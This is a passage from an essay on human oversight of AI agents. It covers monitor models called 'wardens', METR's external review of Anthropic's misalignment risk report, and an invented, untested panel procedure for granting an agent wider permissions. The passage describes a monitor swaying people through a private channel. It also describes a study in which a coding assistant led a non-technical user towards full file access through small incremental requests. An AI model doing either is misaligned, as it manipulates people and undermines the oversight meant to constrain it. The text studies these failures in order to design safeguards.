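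The greater danger is that an organisation will drop its other safeguards. If two approvers must both consent and the adversary wins over each independently at the rates in the experiment, it succeeds 43 per cent of the time without wardens. With one approver and a warden, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so a manager might decide that the second approver is unnecessary. Keeping both approvers and giving each a separate warden would lower the rate to about 9 per cent. If they shared one warden, its mistakes could mislead both, and the rate would be somewhere between 9 and 30 per cent.

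The warden can also persuade people through a private channel. In the investment task, it accidentally strengthened some participants' existing worries about the worst case and turned them against sound advice. A warden with its own aim could do this deliberately. An organisation can guard against that by putting the warden's notes on the shared record, where colleagues can see them and the first model can respond. It can also choose a warden from a different developer, so that the two models are less likely to have the same preferences.

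### What an outside reviewer can establish

A warden only watches conversations. Someone outside the developer also has to judge its whole case for trusting its models, because its own staff are badly placed to do so. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review assesses Anthropic's claim, made in its August risk report, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means having aims that their developer did not intend.

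The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples that readers of the public report could not see made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

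The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, but not whether the company had left something out or whether its tests would give the same results if someone else ran them. The Gujarat regulator was in a similar position before anyone repeated the auditors' measurements.

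People who grant permissions to an AI system should write down why they approved, so that a stronger model doesn't automatically get the permissions they gave a weaker one. If they judged a model safe mainly because it wasn't capable enough to do much harm, that judgment may not hold for its successor. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

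Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions during the company's review of the text. But reviewers who know a company has a veto may soften a criticism before anyone asks them to, and the public may never hear of a review that a company blocked.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important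 evidence it could not discuss.

The company's reason is fair, but outsiders must still rely on one organisation's reading of evidence they can't see. That is a weakness here because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could show the same evidence, in confidence, to a second reviewer whom neither it nor METR had chosen. If the two reviewers disagreed, the public would learn that the result depended on who reviewed the evidence, and no one would have to reveal a secret.

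### An illustration: wider permissions for an AI agent

The following procedure is an invented example. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are only illustrative.

A company uses an AI agent to fix its software. An engineer now approves every change, but the team that works with the agent wants it to install changes overnight by itself.

1. **Request.** The team lists the exact permissions it wants, the reasons and an end date. The agent may add up to 1,000 words. After that, it may not raise the subject with anyone.
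2. **Evidence.** Two engineers from another team take the agent's past errors directly from the system logs and run tests that the agent has not seen. Everything goes into one shared record, which marks any text that an AI model wrote.
3. **Draw.** On the morning of the review, the company draws five reviewers by lot from a pool of 40 trained staff. It keeps their names secret until they have decided.
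4. **Sealed opinions.** Each reviewer reads the record alone, without an AI adviser, and records a vote and a reason. Software then reveals all five votes at once. If fewer than three reviewers approve, the request fails.
5. **Discussion.** The five meet, and a colleague with no vote argues against the request. They can put written questions to the agent. Its answers go into the record, along with comments from a warden made by a different developer.
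6. **Final vote.** Four of the five must approve. A reviewer who changes from no to yes has to name the item in the record that made the difference.
7. **Delay.** The permission takes effect after ten working days. Meanwhile an examiner who has not talked to the agent or the panel checks the most important facts at their source. The examiner or any reviewer can cancel the request, and it lapses if the examiner does not finish.
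8. **Stopping.** The permission ends after 90 days, or as soon as the company changes the model behind the agent. Any of the 40 staff can suspend it at once. A suspension lasts a week, and the examiner or any of the five reviewers can renew it. Lifting it early takes four votes.

The reviewers work without an adviser at first because the analysts in Anthropic's trial chose what their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Requiring at least three sealed votes in favour protects against a persuasive colleague. Suppose each of the five reviewers independently has a 30 per cent chance of approving a bad request after reading the record and, in the worst case, a single supporter can persuade everyone else in the meeting. Without the sealed round, the request would succeed whenever at least one reviewer began in favour, which happens 83 per cent of the time. With the three-vote minimum, it would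 succeed 16 per cent of the time.

The examiner guards against a false record. Suppose 10 per cent of bad requests come with evidence that misleads everyone who relies on it, and five reviewers judge the rest independently. The four-of-five rule lets through about 3 per cent of the rest, so about 13 per cent of all bad requests succeed. An examiner who catches 70 per cent of what gets past the panel would cut that to about 4 per cent. Requiring a unanimous vote instead would cut it only to about 10 per cent and would block many more sound requests.

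The procedure has no exception for emergencies. If a repair can't wait for the panel, an engineer can approve that one change in the usual way, at any hour. Engineers can also do this during a suspension, so a mistaken suspension slows the company somewhat but doesn't leave its software broken.

The pool from which reviewers are drawn is a weaker point. If all 40 staff work with the same model every day, it may have shaped their views long before the draw, and reading the record alone for a morning won't undo that. The company could draw two of the five reviewers from another organisation that uses a different model. Those two would need to see the whole record and run some tests of their own. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as METR's reviewers in October.

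All this might take a dozen working days of staff time, so the company would use it only for large requests and let one engineer approve small ones. An agent could then use a series of small requests to get something the panel would have refused. Wachowiak and colleagues had the coding assistant do this in one version of the file-access task, where it led a non-technical user towards full access through small yes-or-no requests. The company should therefore add up everything the agent has gained since the last panel met, and call a new panel when the total would have needed one as a single request.
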